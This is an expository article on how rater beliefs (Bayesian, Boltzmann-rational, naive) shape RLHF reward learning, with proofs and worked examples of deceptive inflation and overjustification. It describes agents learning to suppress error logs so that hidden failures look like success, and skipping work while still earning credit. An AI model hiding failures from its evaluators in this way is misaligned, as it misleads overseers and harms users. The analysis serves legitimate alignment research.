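# Bayesian, Boltzmann-rational and naive raters in models of evaluator deception

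## How a rater's beliefs and choices enter the training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on judgements of their behaviour. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good performance, and have used versions of it to train ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Claude. The rater is the person or model whose judgements supply the training signal. Raters often see only part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT's users, who can give an answer a thumbs up or down without having seen the web pages the model read to write it. If training rewards behaviour that looks good in this partial view, the system can learn to make its behaviour look better than it is.

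Whether a model learns to deceive its evaluator depends a good deal on the rater. Theoretical work uses the labels "Bayesian", "Boltzmann-rational" and "naive" to describe two steps in a rater's judgment. A rater first forms a belief about what happened and then turns that belief into a verdict. "Bayesian" and "naive" describe how the rater forms the belief, while "Boltzmann-rational" describes how the rater chooses a verdict based on it. A Boltzmann-rational rater can therefore be either Bayesian or naive.

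### Learning a reward from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment gives the agent a reward as it acts, and the agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the environment's reward with a human overseer who looks at two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. A program uses many such picks to fit a reward model, a function that scores each behaviour, with preferred behaviours scoring higher. The policy then trains on these scores as if they were the real reward.

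Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores produce picks, usually the Bradley–Terry model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If each strength is written as $e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the item's score, the probability becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, so only the difference in scores matters. Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Two equal items split the picks evenly, an item one point ahead wins about 73% of the time, and an item five points ahead wins more than 99% of the time. The program adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that the labels may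 come from AI feedback as well as from people, which doesn't change the arithmetic.

The noise in this model is useful because $\sigma$ can be inverted to calculate the difference between two behaviours' scores from how often the rater prefers one to the other. Lang and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Skalse and co-authors showing that if the rater sees everything and chooses by this rule, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every course of behaviour (its total reward by the rater's own values) up to an additive constant. Adding a constant to every return never changes which policy is best, so occasional wrong choices by a rater with a full view don't prevent these comparisons from identifying the best policy.

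A plain reward model cannot distinguish between the reasons a rater might have for a preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The rater might like a confident tone for its own sake, or might have taken it as a sign that the answer was correct. The model gives confidence a higher score in both cases, even though in the second the rater only wanted correct answers.

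### The software-installation example

Lang and colleagues built a small example in which a rater's factual mistake leads to an error in the reward. An agent working in a user's terminal has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then, if it is worth trying, CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with `2>/dev/null` added to the command, which discards error messages. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability $p$ whether or not errors are suppressed. If it succeeds, the log shows a success message with either kind of logging.

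The drivers are worth 1 point to the user, a working CUDA a further 10, and a failed attempt costs 5. The user may also dislike having a failure hidden, and a penalty $r \geq 0$ covers that. The totals are:

- CUDA installed: 11
- CUDA failed, with the error in the log: −4
- CUDA failed, with the error suppressed: −4 − $r$
- stopped after the drivers: 1

With normal logging, an attempt is worth $11 - 15(1-p)$ on average, so an agent that served the user's interests would try when $p$ is above one third and stop otherwise.

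The rater sees only the log. A CUDA success message is always worth 11, and an error message is always worth −4. A log that confirms the drivers and then shows nothing further is ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and suppressed the error. On seeing this log, the rater assigns probability $p_H$ to a hidden failure and $1 - p_H$ to the harmless explanation.

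### From the log to a belief

In the general theory of Lang and colleagues, the rater's belief $p_H$ can be any probability distribution over the possible histories, even an unreasonable one. In their example, the rater also believes only in histories that could have produced the log. An appendix describes a Bayesian rater as a special case. This rater knows how the environment works and how the log is produced, starts with a prior over the policies the agent might be following, and updates on each new observation by Bayes' rule.

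For example, suppose the rater expects that, of ten agents that have installed the drivers, four will stop, four will try CUDA with normal logging and two will try it with errors suppressed. The rater also expects half of all attempts to fail. The logs are then silent for the four agents that stopped and for one agent whose failure was hidden, so $p_H$ is 1/5.

Once the agent has learned to suppress errors every time, every silent log hides a failure. A *fixed-prior Bayesian rater*, whose expectations about the agent don't change as the agent learns, still puts the probability of a hidden failure at 1/5. A *policy-aware Bayesian rater* knows the policy that produced the log and puts it at 1. Both raters apply Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in what they know about the agent.

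A *naive rater* takes observations at face value. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer and acts as though the temperature is 37, without considering that somebody might have set the reading to send a message. For the installation log, the natural equivalent is $p_H = 0$, where the rater sees no error message and concludes that there was no error. A perfect Bayesian reasoner who had never heard of `2>/dev/null`, and so gave it no weight in the prior, would reach the same belief. In this example, the naive rater's belief is the most trusting in a range of fixed beliefs.

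People don't hold probabilities for whole sequences of machine states. In a follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) argue that people think in features, such as whether a ball is in the hand or whether a proof is correct. Their opening example is an early OpenAI experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved because they believed the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball. Their approval was sincere, and it was correct for the behaviour they believed they saw. Lang and Forré propose crediting the approval to grasping rather than to hovering, which would work if the training system had access to the raters' beliefs. They also allow for raters who see everything and still get a feature wrong, such as someone who reads every line of a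 proof but lacks the training to judge it.

A rater's choice can also depend on what they believe will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly and compares two unfinished routes, one of which heads for the left edge. The person will prefer that route if they believe the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, but will prefer the other if they believe the left side is a dead end. If the grid does not wrap round, a learner that models the grid correctly, and models the rater as knowing its layout, will wrongly interpret a choice of the left-hand route as a preference for the left side of the grid.

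### From the belief to a choice

Given a belief, the rater can work out what a log seems to be worth. For the silent log this is $(1-p_H)\cdot 1 + p_H(-4-r)$, which simplifies to $1 - p_H(5+r)$. Boltzmann-rational choice then means picking the option that seems better with a probability that rises smoothly with how much better it seems. Lang and colleagues take the Bradley–Terry formula and put the belief inside it. For two observations $o$ and $o'$,

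$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbf{E}_{B(\cdot\mid o)}[G] - \mathbf{E}_{B(\cdot\mid o')}[G]\big)\Big).$$

Here $G$ is the true return of a history, $B(\cdot\mid o)$ is the rater's belief after seeing $o$, and $\mathbf{E}$ averages $G$ over that belief. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how reliably the rater picks the option that seems better. The rater picks either option with nearly equal probability when $\beta$ is near zero, and almost always picks the one that seems better when $\beta$ is very large.

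The table shows both steps for three raters. Each compares a silent log with a log that shows a failed CUDA installation, worth −4. The penalty $r$ is 1 and the agent always suppresses errors, so the silent log hides a failure worth −5. The fixed-prior rater has the expectations from the ten-agent example.

| How the belief forms | Suspicion $p_H$ | What the silent log seems worth | Boltzmann-rational rater with β = 1 prefers the silent log | Rater who always picks what seems better |
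|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-prior Bayesian | 0.2 | −0.2 | 98% of the time | silent log |
| Policy-aware Bayesian | 1 | −5 | 27% of the time | logged failure |
| Naive | 0 | 1 | 99% of the time | silent log |

A rater who had watched the whole terminal session would still prefer the silent run 27% of the time at β = 1, because of ordinary choice noise around a correct belief. The 98% in the first row comes from the rater's belief, so raising $\beta$ would only make the fixed-prior rater prefer the hidden failure more consistently. A more suspicious rater, with a higher $p_H$, would lower that rate, and past a certain level of $p_H$ the preference flips.

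Emmons and colleagues use both kinds of pairing. In one of their examples, a Boltzmann-rational person with calibrated beliefs, meaning beliefs that match the real frequencies, must choose between two flags for a terminal command. In their experiment, simulated people choose among products by Boltzmann choice over the values they observe. When the assistant conceals a product's value, the simulated person never picks that product and infers nothing from the concealment.

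Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice formula is false as a description of people. It assumes that raters compute an average return in their heads, and it leaves out errors that research on human judgement has documented. They call it an optimistic assumption and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. This defence seems right for a warning about what can go wrong, but it would be weaker for a result that some training method is safe.

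### What training then aims at

Standard reward learning fits a reward model as though the rater had seen everything. The picks came from the formula with a belief inside it, and the program fits the formula without one. When each history always produces the same observation, as in the installation example, Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited data the program recovers, up to a constant, the *apparent return*:

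$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbf{E}_{B(\cdot\mid O(s))}[G],$$

where $s$ is a history and $O(s)$ is what the rater sees of it. If the same history can lead to different observations, the definition averages over those too. The noise parameter $\beta$ has dropped out and the belief has stayed in.

Stopping and failing silently have the same apparent return, $1 - p_H(5+r)$, because they leave the same log. For the fixed-prior rater in the table, this return is −0.2. The rater therefore underestimates the return of an agent that stopped, which is actually 1, by 1.2 points, and overestimates the return of an agent that hid a failure by 4.8 points. Training then optimizes the policy to maximize its average apparent return.

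Scott Emmons, who worked on both papers, gave Filan a more everyday example in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, describing how he cleaned the house as a child. Dirt swept under the couch still lowers the true return, but the apparent return is his parents' judgment of the floor they can see. He also said that, by design, the account makes no assumptions about what goes on inside the agent. The agent need not model the rater's mind, because training reinforces whatever it tries that scores well.

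In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the gap between true and apparent return from earlier work but drop the explicit model of the rater's belief. They map the observation directly to a reward, arguing that hand-specified belief models do not carry over to open-ended tasks in which agents work in free-form language. This is a fair engineering objection, but a single score for how good the behavior looks cannot distinguish a rater who was fooled from one who knew what happened and liked it.

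### Two uses of "naive"

The two main theory papers apply the word "naive" to different things. Lang and colleagues write of a "naive application of RLHF", where the word describes the learning algorithm, which ignores the rater's limited view, and not the rater. In one of their experiments, the simulated rater is suspicious and gives a 90% probability to a hidden failure on seeing a silent log. The row of results is still labeled "naive" because of how the program fitted the reward.

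Emmons and colleagues apply the word "naive" to the human. They study assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant share one set of goals that only the person knows. RLHF is the special case in which the person can only choose between pairs of behaviours. A person "observes naively" if they take observations at face value, which is the sense used in the table above. The paper also says that a person "acts naively" when they simply choose the option with the best immediate result and never use a choice to send the assistant a message. Someone with perfectly accurate beliefs can still act naively, because the term describes how they choose.

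An algorithm that is naive in the first sense can therefore train on the choices of a very suspicious rater. Conversely, a designer who knows that a rater takes silent logs as a good sign can set $p_H = 0$ in the reward model, but this does not make the rater any less naive.

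## What is proved for a rater with any fixed belief

Standard reward learning trains an agent to maximize its average apparent return, which can be too high or too low because the rater can misjudge a history. Lang and colleagues prove that when this error leads training to a worse policy than the user could have had, the agent has made the rater overestimate it more, given up true return in a way that makes the rater underestimate it less, or both. This holds for any belief the rater has, as long as the belief stays the same while the agent learns.

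### Overestimation and underestimation

For a history $s$, the overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short:

$$E^+(s)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big),\qquad E^-(s)=\max\big(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

At least one of these is zero for every history.

A policy can produce many histories, so its value and errors are defined as averages over them. Its true value $J(\pi)$ is its average true return, its apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is its average apparent return, and $\overline{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\overline{E}^-(\pi)$ are its average errors. If every answer is either right (worth 1) or wrong (worth 0), and the rater fully accepts or fully rejects it, then $\overline{E}^+$ is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and $\overline{E}^-$ is the share that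 are right but rejected.

Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparing a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in the theorem is the best policy by true value. Deceptive inflation means that

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi)>\overline{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

so the rater overestimates the agent more and the agent scores higher. Overjustification means that

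$$\overline{E}^-(\pi)<\overline{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

so the rater underestimates the agent less and the user is worse off. Correcting a rater's undue pessimism is normally a good thing, and the condition on $J$ is there to pick out the cases where it costs too much. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student with one hour a week with an advisor. The student could cover last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. A student who spends the whole hour on last week's work leaves the advisor better informed about it, but they never get to the next steps.

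### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 4.5 of the paper assumes that each history always produces the same observation, that the developers use standard reward learning with unlimited comparisons, and that training then finds a policy that maximizes apparent value. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that maximizes true value but not apparent value, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be a policy that maximizes apparent value but not true value. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

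The proof takes four steps.

1. For every history, $E^+(s)-E^-(s)=G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)$. If the rater overestimates the history, $E^+$ is the whole difference and $E^-$ is zero. If the rater underestimates it, $E^+$ is zero and $-E^-$ is the whole difference.
2. Averaging over the histories that a policy produces gives $\overline{E}^+(\pi)-\overline{E}^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$.
3. Write this equation for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ and for $\pi^*$, subtract one from the other, and rearrange:

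$$\big[\overline{E}^+(\pi_{\text{obs}})-\overline{E}^+(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\overline{E}^-(\pi^*)-\overline{E}^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]=\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}})-J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big].$$

4. Both brackets on the right are positive, because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ and is worse. So at least one bracket on the left is positive. If overestimation rose, the policy also looks better, which makes it deceptive inflation. If underestimation fell, the policy is also worse, which makes it overjustification.

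Theorem D.3 in the paper's appendix restates the result, but its proof reverses the inequality between the two true values. The lemma behind it uses the correct direction, so the argument still holds. The restatement also drops the condition that $\pi^*$ falls short of the highest apparent value. This omission matters because it allows ties, and the CUDA example below includes a tie where neither failure occurs.

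The four steps do not depend on how the rater arrived at $G_{\text{obs}}$. The rater could be a careful Bayesian, take every log at face value, or assign returns to logs at random. The steps are this general because their algebra works for any two scores. The assumptions are needed for the substantive claim, which is that training maximizes apparent value.

The learning program recovers the difference between two histories' apparent returns from the log-odds of the rater's choice between them. If one history can produce several different logs, the choice probability is an average over those logs. The log-odds of that average generally differ from the average of the log-odds, so the learned score can differ from apparent return. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover training with random observations, though this doesn't make such training any safer. The derivation also assumes a reward model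 that can give a whole history any score, whereas many reward models add up a score for each step.

The proof requires a fixed belief because it compares both policies using the same apparent return, so it does not cover a rater who knows each policy and adjusts their belief to it.

The four steps apply more widely than the theorem does. They need only two policies, one of which looks better but is worse. Neither has to be optimal by any measure, so the steps could also be applied to a half-trained policy and an earlier version of itself. The assumptions of unlimited data and deterministic observations are needed only to guarantee that training pushes towards higher apparent value. Lang and colleagues use a 2023 convergence result by Hejna and Sadigh to extend the conclusion to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

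### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine which of the two failures will occur, and the examples below show that a small change in the rater's suspicion can affect which one does.

The result also doesn't quantify the damage, although the equation in step 3 gives an upper limit. The rise in overestimation plus the fall in underestimation equals the gain in apparent value plus the loss in true value. The gain in apparent value can't be negative, so the user's loss in true value is at most the combined change in the two errors. The loss can be far smaller than this limit, since a policy can look much better while being only slightly worse.

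The definitions also leave out intention. Lang and colleagues take their notion of deception from a 2024 survey by Park and co-authors, who require that a system systematically cause false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. A higher training score counts as something other than the truth, and neither inequality includes the agent's aims. "Deceptive" is a strong word for this, and a reader who reserves it for deliberate deceit could call the same behaviour "inflation" without affecting the proof.

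### Hiding errors in the CUDA example

Suppose that the CUDA installation succeeds half the time and that the user's extra dislike of a hidden failure is $r=1$. Attempting the installation is truly worth $11-15\times 0.5=3.5$ with normal logging and 3 with errors suppressed, because half the runs then incur the extra penalty of 1. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1. The best policy is therefore to attempt the installation with normal logging.

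Under normal logging, the rater can always tell what happened, so that policy also seems worth 3.5. The apparent value of suppressing errors depends on the rater's suspicion of a silent log, $p_H$. Half the runs end in a visible success worth 11, and half end in a silent log that seems worth $1-6p_H$, so the average is $6-3p_H$.

| Suspicion $p_H$ | Suppressing errors seems worth | Normal logging seems worth | Training selects |
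|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3.5 | suppressing errors |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | suppressing errors |
| 5/6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | either |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | normal logging |

At $p_H=0$, the rater overestimates the error-suppressing agent by 3 points on average, while the user loses only half a point compared with the best policy. At $p_H=0.5$, the overestimate is 1.5 points and the loss is still half a point.

The threshold follows from the one case in which the two policies differ, a failed installation. Suppressing the error pays when the silent log seems worth more than the logged error, so when

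$$1-p_H(5+r)>-4,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}.$$

Whether training favours honest logging over suppression does not depend on the chance of success. With $r=1$, it favours honest logging only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure, which is a lot of suspicion for a log that shows nothing wrong. The threshold falls as the user's dislike of hidden failures grows, to one half at $r=5$ and one fifth at $r=20$, because the same suspicion then lowers the silent log's score by more. At $r=0$, where the user doesn't mind hidden failures, training favours suppression unless the rater is certain that the silent log hides one.

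In the third row of the table, suppression and normal logging tie for the highest apparent value, though suppression isn't the best policy. The rater overestimates suppression by half a point, but this isn't deceptive inflation because suppression doesn't score higher than normal logging. It isn't overjustification either, because neither policy has any underestimation error.

Lang and colleagues checked the threshold in simulation. Their program computed a synthetic rater's choice probabilities for every pair of histories, fitted a reward to them by logistic regression, and calculated the best policy for that reward. As they varied $p_H$ and $r$, the learned policy switched exactly where the formula predicts. The program used exact probabilities rather than sampled choices, so the result confirms the algebra but is little evidence of how people or finite datasets behave.

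### The cost of suspicion

Suppose now that the installation succeeds only one time in ten, still with $r=1$. Trying it is then a bad idea, and the best policy is to install the drivers and stop. Suppose also that the rater is very suspicious of silence, as a developer might conclude raters should be, and puts a 90% probability on a hidden failure after a silent log.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value at $p_H=0.9$ |
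|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, with errors suppressed | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Try, with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Stopping is the right choice, but it looks worst to the rater because it leaves the same log as a hidden failure. Training instead selects attempting the installation with normal logging. The installation will probably fail, but the error message proves that the agent didn't hide a failure. This is overjustification, because the rater's underestimate drops from 5.4 points to zero while the user loses 3.5 points.

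A more trusting rater doesn't help here. To the rater, suppressing errors always seems better than stopping, by $p\,(10+p_H(5+r))$, where $p$ is the chance of success. This is because a suppressed attempt leaves either the same log as stopping or a visible success. Lang and colleagues conclude that for any success probability above zero and below one third, standard reward learning can't find the best policy, whatever the rater believes. Below the threshold of 5/6, the agent suppresses errors and the user loses 4.4 points, so even in this example the suspicious rater does slightly better than the trusting one.

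### An example where the best policy never wins

In the NumPy example from Lang and colleagues, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Default logging reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. A verbose option adds a long report, which the user would rather not see after a success. A log that confirms Python and shows nothing more could mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent never tried. Let $p_D$ be the probability that the rater gives to the successful installation, so a higher $p_D$ means a more optimistic rater.

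Score stopping after Python as 1 point. A quiet success is then worth 6 in total, a verbose success $6-r$, and a failure, which always shows in the log, 0. With an even chance of success and $r=1$, the values are:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value | At $p_D=0.1$ | At $p_D=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 1 | $1+5p_D$ | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Try, default logging | 3 | $0.5+2.5p_D$ | 0.75 | 2.75 |
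| Try, verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Skipping the work beats verbose logging when $1+5p_D>2.5$, or $p_D>0.3$. If the rater is optimistic enough to exceed this threshold, the agent does nothing and still gets credit for the work, while a more pessimistic rater leads it to do the work and attach an unwanted report.

The best policy, trying to install NumPy with default logging, loses to skipping the installation at every value of $p_D$. Trying produces the quiet log half the time and an error the other half, while skipping produces the quiet log every time. The rater always prefers the quiet log to the error.

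Learning an accurate belief from a well-behaved agent makes the rater's error worse. If the agent always tried with default logging, it would have succeeded whenever the log was quiet, and $p_D=1$ would be correct. A rater who learned that belief and kept it would give an agent that skips the work a score of 6, twice the score it would give the honest agent.

The example also shows that the definitions fit their names only loosely. At $p_D=0.9$ the agent that skips NumPy shows deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 4.5. It also counts as overjustification, which requires only that underestimation and true value both fall. The rater underestimated the honest agent by 0.25 on average, and that error disappears when the agent stops installing anything, while the true value falls. Skipping the work does not resemble the student who talks for the whole hour, but the definition doesn't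 require the agent to have given up true value in order to reduce underestimation.

In simulation, the NumPy results matched the formula less closely than the CUDA results. In four settings the learned agent used verbose logging where the formula predicted it would skip the installation. A likely reason is that the reward model gave each state a score and added the scores. Apparent return is such a sum in the CUDA example, but it can't be in the NumPy example, because the rater gives a quiet log extra credit that no single state accounts for. A reward model that compromised between the scores would undervalue skipping and overvalue a visible failure, which fits the direction of the four mismatches.

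### Environments that no choice rule can rescue

So far the rater has compared options by expected return and chosen between them with some noise. Lang and colleagues construct a small environment, Example D.4, in which no rule for choosing works, even a strategic one such as deliberately marking down silent logs to discourage the agent from producing them.

The agent chooses once among three options. Option $a$ is an open failure. Option $b$ is a failure that looks like a success. Option $c$ is an honest attempt, which usually succeeds but has a small chance of ending in the same open failure as $a$. (The paper uses only letters, and this is one reading that fits them.) The two failures are equally bad for the user, and a real success is better. The rater can't tell a real success from the fake one.

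The rater may choose between logs with any probabilities, but fake and real success still look identical, so the learned reward gives them the same score. If that score is higher than the score for open failure, training selects the fake success, because it always produces the good-looking log and the honest attempt does so only most of the time. If the score is lower, training selects the open failure. If the scores are equal, all the options tie and training does not favor the honest one.

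This is the NumPy example with the verbose option removed. A perfect reasoner with the same view and the same training method would do no better here, so the problem doesn't always lie in the rater's reasoning. Letting the rater see more would help, as would changing how the learning program uses the verdicts. The example proves only that such environments exist. In the CUDA example, standard training does lead to the best policy when the success probability is above one third and the rater is suspicious enough.

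### Misleading agents and bad policies

Lang and colleagues show in Example D.7 that an agent can mislead the rater and still act optimally, so a misled rater is not a reliable sign that training has gone wrong. In the example, an agent chooses among four actions. Actions $a$ and $b$ produce one log, $c$ and $d$ produce another, and the rater considers the two actions behind each log equally likely.

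For example, the conditions hold when $a$ is worth 10, $b$ −20, $c$ 4 and $d$ 2, and an agent attempting $d$ has a small chance of doing $b$ instead. The rater values the log for $a$ and $b$ at −5 and the log for $c$ and $d$ at 3. Training selects $c$, which produces the higher-rated log without risking $b$. The rater underestimates the agent, because $c$ is worth 4 rather than 3. The user still loses 6 points, because $a$ was the best action and the rater couldn't distinguish it from $b$.

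If we raise $d$ to 12 and change nothing else, the log for $c$ and $d$ seems worth 8 to the rater. Training still selects $c$, for the same reason as before, but now the rater overestimates it by 4 points. The agent's incentives and conduct are the same in both cases. Training rewards a high apparent return, and whether that return is too high or too low depends on what else could have produced the same log.

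The best policy can also be misleading. Suppose the four actions are worth 10, 6, 2 and −2, and an agent attempting $a$ ends up doing $d$ half the time. Attempting $a$ is then worth only 4 on average, so $b$ is the best choice at 6. Training selects $b$, which the rater values at 8. The rater overestimates it by 2 points, but the user loses nothing. An audit can therefore correctly find that raters overestimate a model, but showing that this error harmed the user requires comparing the model with another policy.

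An agent can also mislead a rater about things it didn't do. In Example D.6, chance decides where an episode starts, and the agent chooses only its route afterwards. Suppose a bad start is worth −10 points to the user and a good start is worth 1. After a bad start, the agent can go straight to the end or first pass through a second state worth 0.9. The rater can't tell the bad start from the good one or from the second state, but seeing two such steps in a row would reveal where the episode began. If the agent goes straight to the end, the rater, at even odds, values the run at −4.5. If it passes through the second state, the rater knows that the total is −9.1. Training selects the direct route, so the agent gives up 0.9 points to hide the bad start. With the signs reversed, the agent takes a detour that loses 0.9 points to show that the start was good.

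### Verdicts that one score cannot summarize

Except in the three-option environment, these results assume that a rater judges logs by giving each one a single score. Lang and colleagues derive apparent return by fixing one history as a reference and scoring every other history by the log-odds that the rater chooses it over the reference. Changing the reference shifts all the scores by the same constant, but only because the log-odds for every pair of logs equal the difference between their scores.

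Suppose instead that a rater has circular preferences, choosing log A over log B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. Odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a score difference of about 0.85, so A should score 0.85 above B and 1.7 above C. But the rater usually picks C over A, so no set of scores can reproduce these choices. If the dataset contains equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three logs the same score, and training favors none of them. If it contains only comparisons of A with B and B with C, A scores highest, and if it contains only comparisons of B with C and C with A, B does. The agent therefore learns to aim for different things depending on which comparisons the developers happened to collect.

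Even a careful rater's belief about one log may depend on the log next to it. Someone who sees a silent CUDA log beside a log with an installation error is reminded that the installation can fail, and may grow suspicious of the silence. The same silence might raise no suspicion next to a log from an agent that never tried CUDA. The rater then has no single belief about the silent log, so the log has no single apparent return.

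The four-step proof still works if the fitted score replaces apparent return, because the algebra doesn't depend on where the score comes from. But "overestimation" then measures how far the reward model is from the truth, so a policy could meet the definition of deceptive inflation without anyone having formed a false belief. This problem doesn't arise in the three-option environment, because its rater only ever sees two different logs and circular preferences require at least three.

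## Theory of Bayesian raters: what they must know before deception stops paying

The theorem of Lang and colleagues holds for a rater whose belief stays the same while the agent learns. A Bayesian rater's belief may well change, because a silent log is weaker evidence that no errors occurred if the agent always suppresses errors than if it never does. A rater can use Bayes' rule to combine its expectations about the agent with a log, but the rule doesn't supply those expectations. Two Bayesian raters with different expectations can therefore judge the same log differently, so that one rewards deception and the other makes it worthless.

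### Knowing every policy that training tries

In an appendix, Lang and colleagues show that apparent value equals true value for a policy-aware Bayesian rater who has full knowledge of the environment and of every policy that training tries:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbf{E}_{o\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{E}[G\mid o,\pi]\big]=\mathbf{E}[G\mid\pi]=J(\pi).$$

The inner average is the rater's estimate of a log's value, and the outer average runs over the logs the policy actually produces. The middle step uses the law of iterated expectations. If someone estimates a quantity correctly for each log, averaging those estimates in proportion to how often each log occurs gives the overall average of the quantity. This holds for any logs, including random or empty ones.

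In the CUDA example, this knowledge removes the incentive to hide errors. With even odds of success and $r=1$, suppressing errors every time scores its true value of 3, less than the 3.5 for normal logging. The rater also handles the three-option environment, where no way of choosing between logs could favour the honest attempt. The fake and real successes produce identical logs, but this rater gives the log a lower score when it comes from the agent that fakes.

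Individual runs can still fool the rater. Suppose an agent stops after the drivers half the time and tries CUDA with errors suppressed the other half. A third of its silent logs then come from hidden failures, so the rater values each silent log at −1. The hidden failures make up a quarter of all runs and are worth −5, so the rater overestimates them by 4. The stops make up half of all runs and are worth 1, so the rater underestimates them by 2. Averaged over all runs, each error is 1 point, so the two cancel and the agent gains nothing from misleading the rater.

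Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and no other result in the paper depends on them. They also point out that such a rater could give correct feedback without observing anything, by calculating the policy's average return, which means that a developer with the same knowledge would have little need for ratings.

The usual training set-up creates another difficulty, because a reward model gives each run one score, whereas the policy-aware rater scores the same run differently depending on the policy that produced it. If developers collect comparisons once, fit a reward model and train against it, the scores remain based on what the rater believed about the agent when making the comparisons, however accurate that belief was.

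### Keeping the same expectations throughout

The fixed-prior Bayesian rater starts every rating from the same prior $B(\pi)$ over policies, and averaging over it gives a probability to every possible run. The rater's beliefs are therefore correct for an agent drawn at random from the prior. The law of iterated expectations applies to that random agent just as it does to a known one, which gives

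$$\int B(\pi)\,\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big]\,d\pi=0.$$

This equation follows from Lang and colleagues' definitions, though they don't state it. The rater overestimates some policies and underestimates others, and the errors cancel over the policies the rater expected.

With even odds of success and $r=1$, the rater from the ten-agent example, who values a silent log at −0.2, makes these errors:

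| Policy | Agents expected, out of ten | True value | Apparent value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 4 | 1 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Try, with normal logging | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Try, with errors suppressed | 2 | 3 | 5.4 | +2.4 |

The errors sum to zero when weighted by the number of agents. But training picks the policy with the highest apparent value, not a random agent from the table, and here that policy is the only one with a positive error.

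To see how general this is, write $e(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$ for a policy's error. Let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ have the highest apparent value and $\pi^*$ the highest true value. Then

$$e(\pi_{\text{obs}})-e(\pi^*)=\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}})-J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]\geq 0,$$

because neither bracket can be negative. So the error on the trained policy is at least as high as the error on the best one. If all the policies that the rater expected had the same true value, the highest-scoring one would also have an error of at least zero, and above zero unless the rater made no errors at all. When true values differ, a good enough policy can win even though the rater underestimates it, so a positive error is a tendency and not a certainty.

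Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, the winner's curse. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes companies bidding for the mineral rights to an unexplored tract of land. Each company's estimate may be right on average, but the company that wins has probably guessed too high. Bidders can protect themselves by bidding less. A rater has to mark down ambiguous logs in particular, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

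In the CUDA example, the discount has to be large, because normal logging wins only if $p_H$ is above 5/6. If success and failure are equally likely, a rater with a fixed prior reaches that level only by expecting more than ten agents that suppress errors for every one that simply stops. Few people would start with that prior, but even that would be too trusting of an agent that has learned to suppress errors every time.

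### Being right about the trained policy

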